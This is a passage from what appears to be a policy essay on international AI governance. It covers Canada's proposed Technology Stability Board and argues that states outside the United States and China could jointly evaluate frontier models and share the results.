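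Canada has pushed hardest for a new institution. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, was discussing one with foreign counterparts in September, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). The Canadian proposal is now called the Technology Stability Board, and Uuk reports that the signatories of an open letter have urged EU leaders to back it. On 3 December, Solomon said governments needed to set something up very quickly (Karadeglija, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, 2026).

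The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, once chaired. The board coordinates financial regulators and reviews their work but cannot bind them. An AI board with similar powers could recommend standards and publish assessments of national regulators, and each host country would decide how much weight to give them.

Carney also discussed AI with China's president, Xi Jinping, on 17 November. They agreed to strengthen cooperation, according to Canada's account, which gives no mechanism or timetable (EconoTimes, *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks*, 2026).

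### What other states can do without the United States and China

Trager and colleagues suggest that a small group of states could start the IAIO and admit others later. A group without the United States and China could certify its members, but those members have few frontier developers, so there would be few licences to recognise. Its trade sanctions would also hurt its own members. If Canada, Japan and the European countries banned models from uncertified states, they would lose access to most of the best ones. Their threat to withhold chips would have little effect on the United States, whose companies design most of them.

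These states would do better to begin as joint hosts. They could set up one evaluation team, test each important American or Chinese model once, and share the results. Each government would then apply its own limits, so the members would not have to agree on how much risk to accept. A country with no evaluators could follow a member whose judgement it trusted. Members would be recognising test results, which they can do without the home state signing an agreement.

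The team would need access to the models. It could download many of the Chinese ones, but for American models it would depend on the companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft committed in Paris to support independent evaluation, but only where appropriate and in line with existing arrangements. Google and Meta made no such commitment there. To encourage companies to give access, the members could reward them, for example with one review in place of ten, and could bar hospitals and government departments from using a model that the team had not tested.

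The US government could still use export controls, as it did in June 2026, to stop a company from giving a foreign team early access. The team would then have to test American models after their public release, with all the ordinary safeguards switched on. It would miss some dangers, but it would still find more of them than ten governments that had done no testing would.

A joint team could also prepare for certification by publishing what it would need to know about the American regime. The American framework is currently secret, but if Congress passed a public licensing law, the team could start comparing American decisions with its own results for the same models. According to Uuk's summary of a *Financial Times* article, EU officials hope the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections will make an international agreement more likely. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said working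 with Congress would take time.
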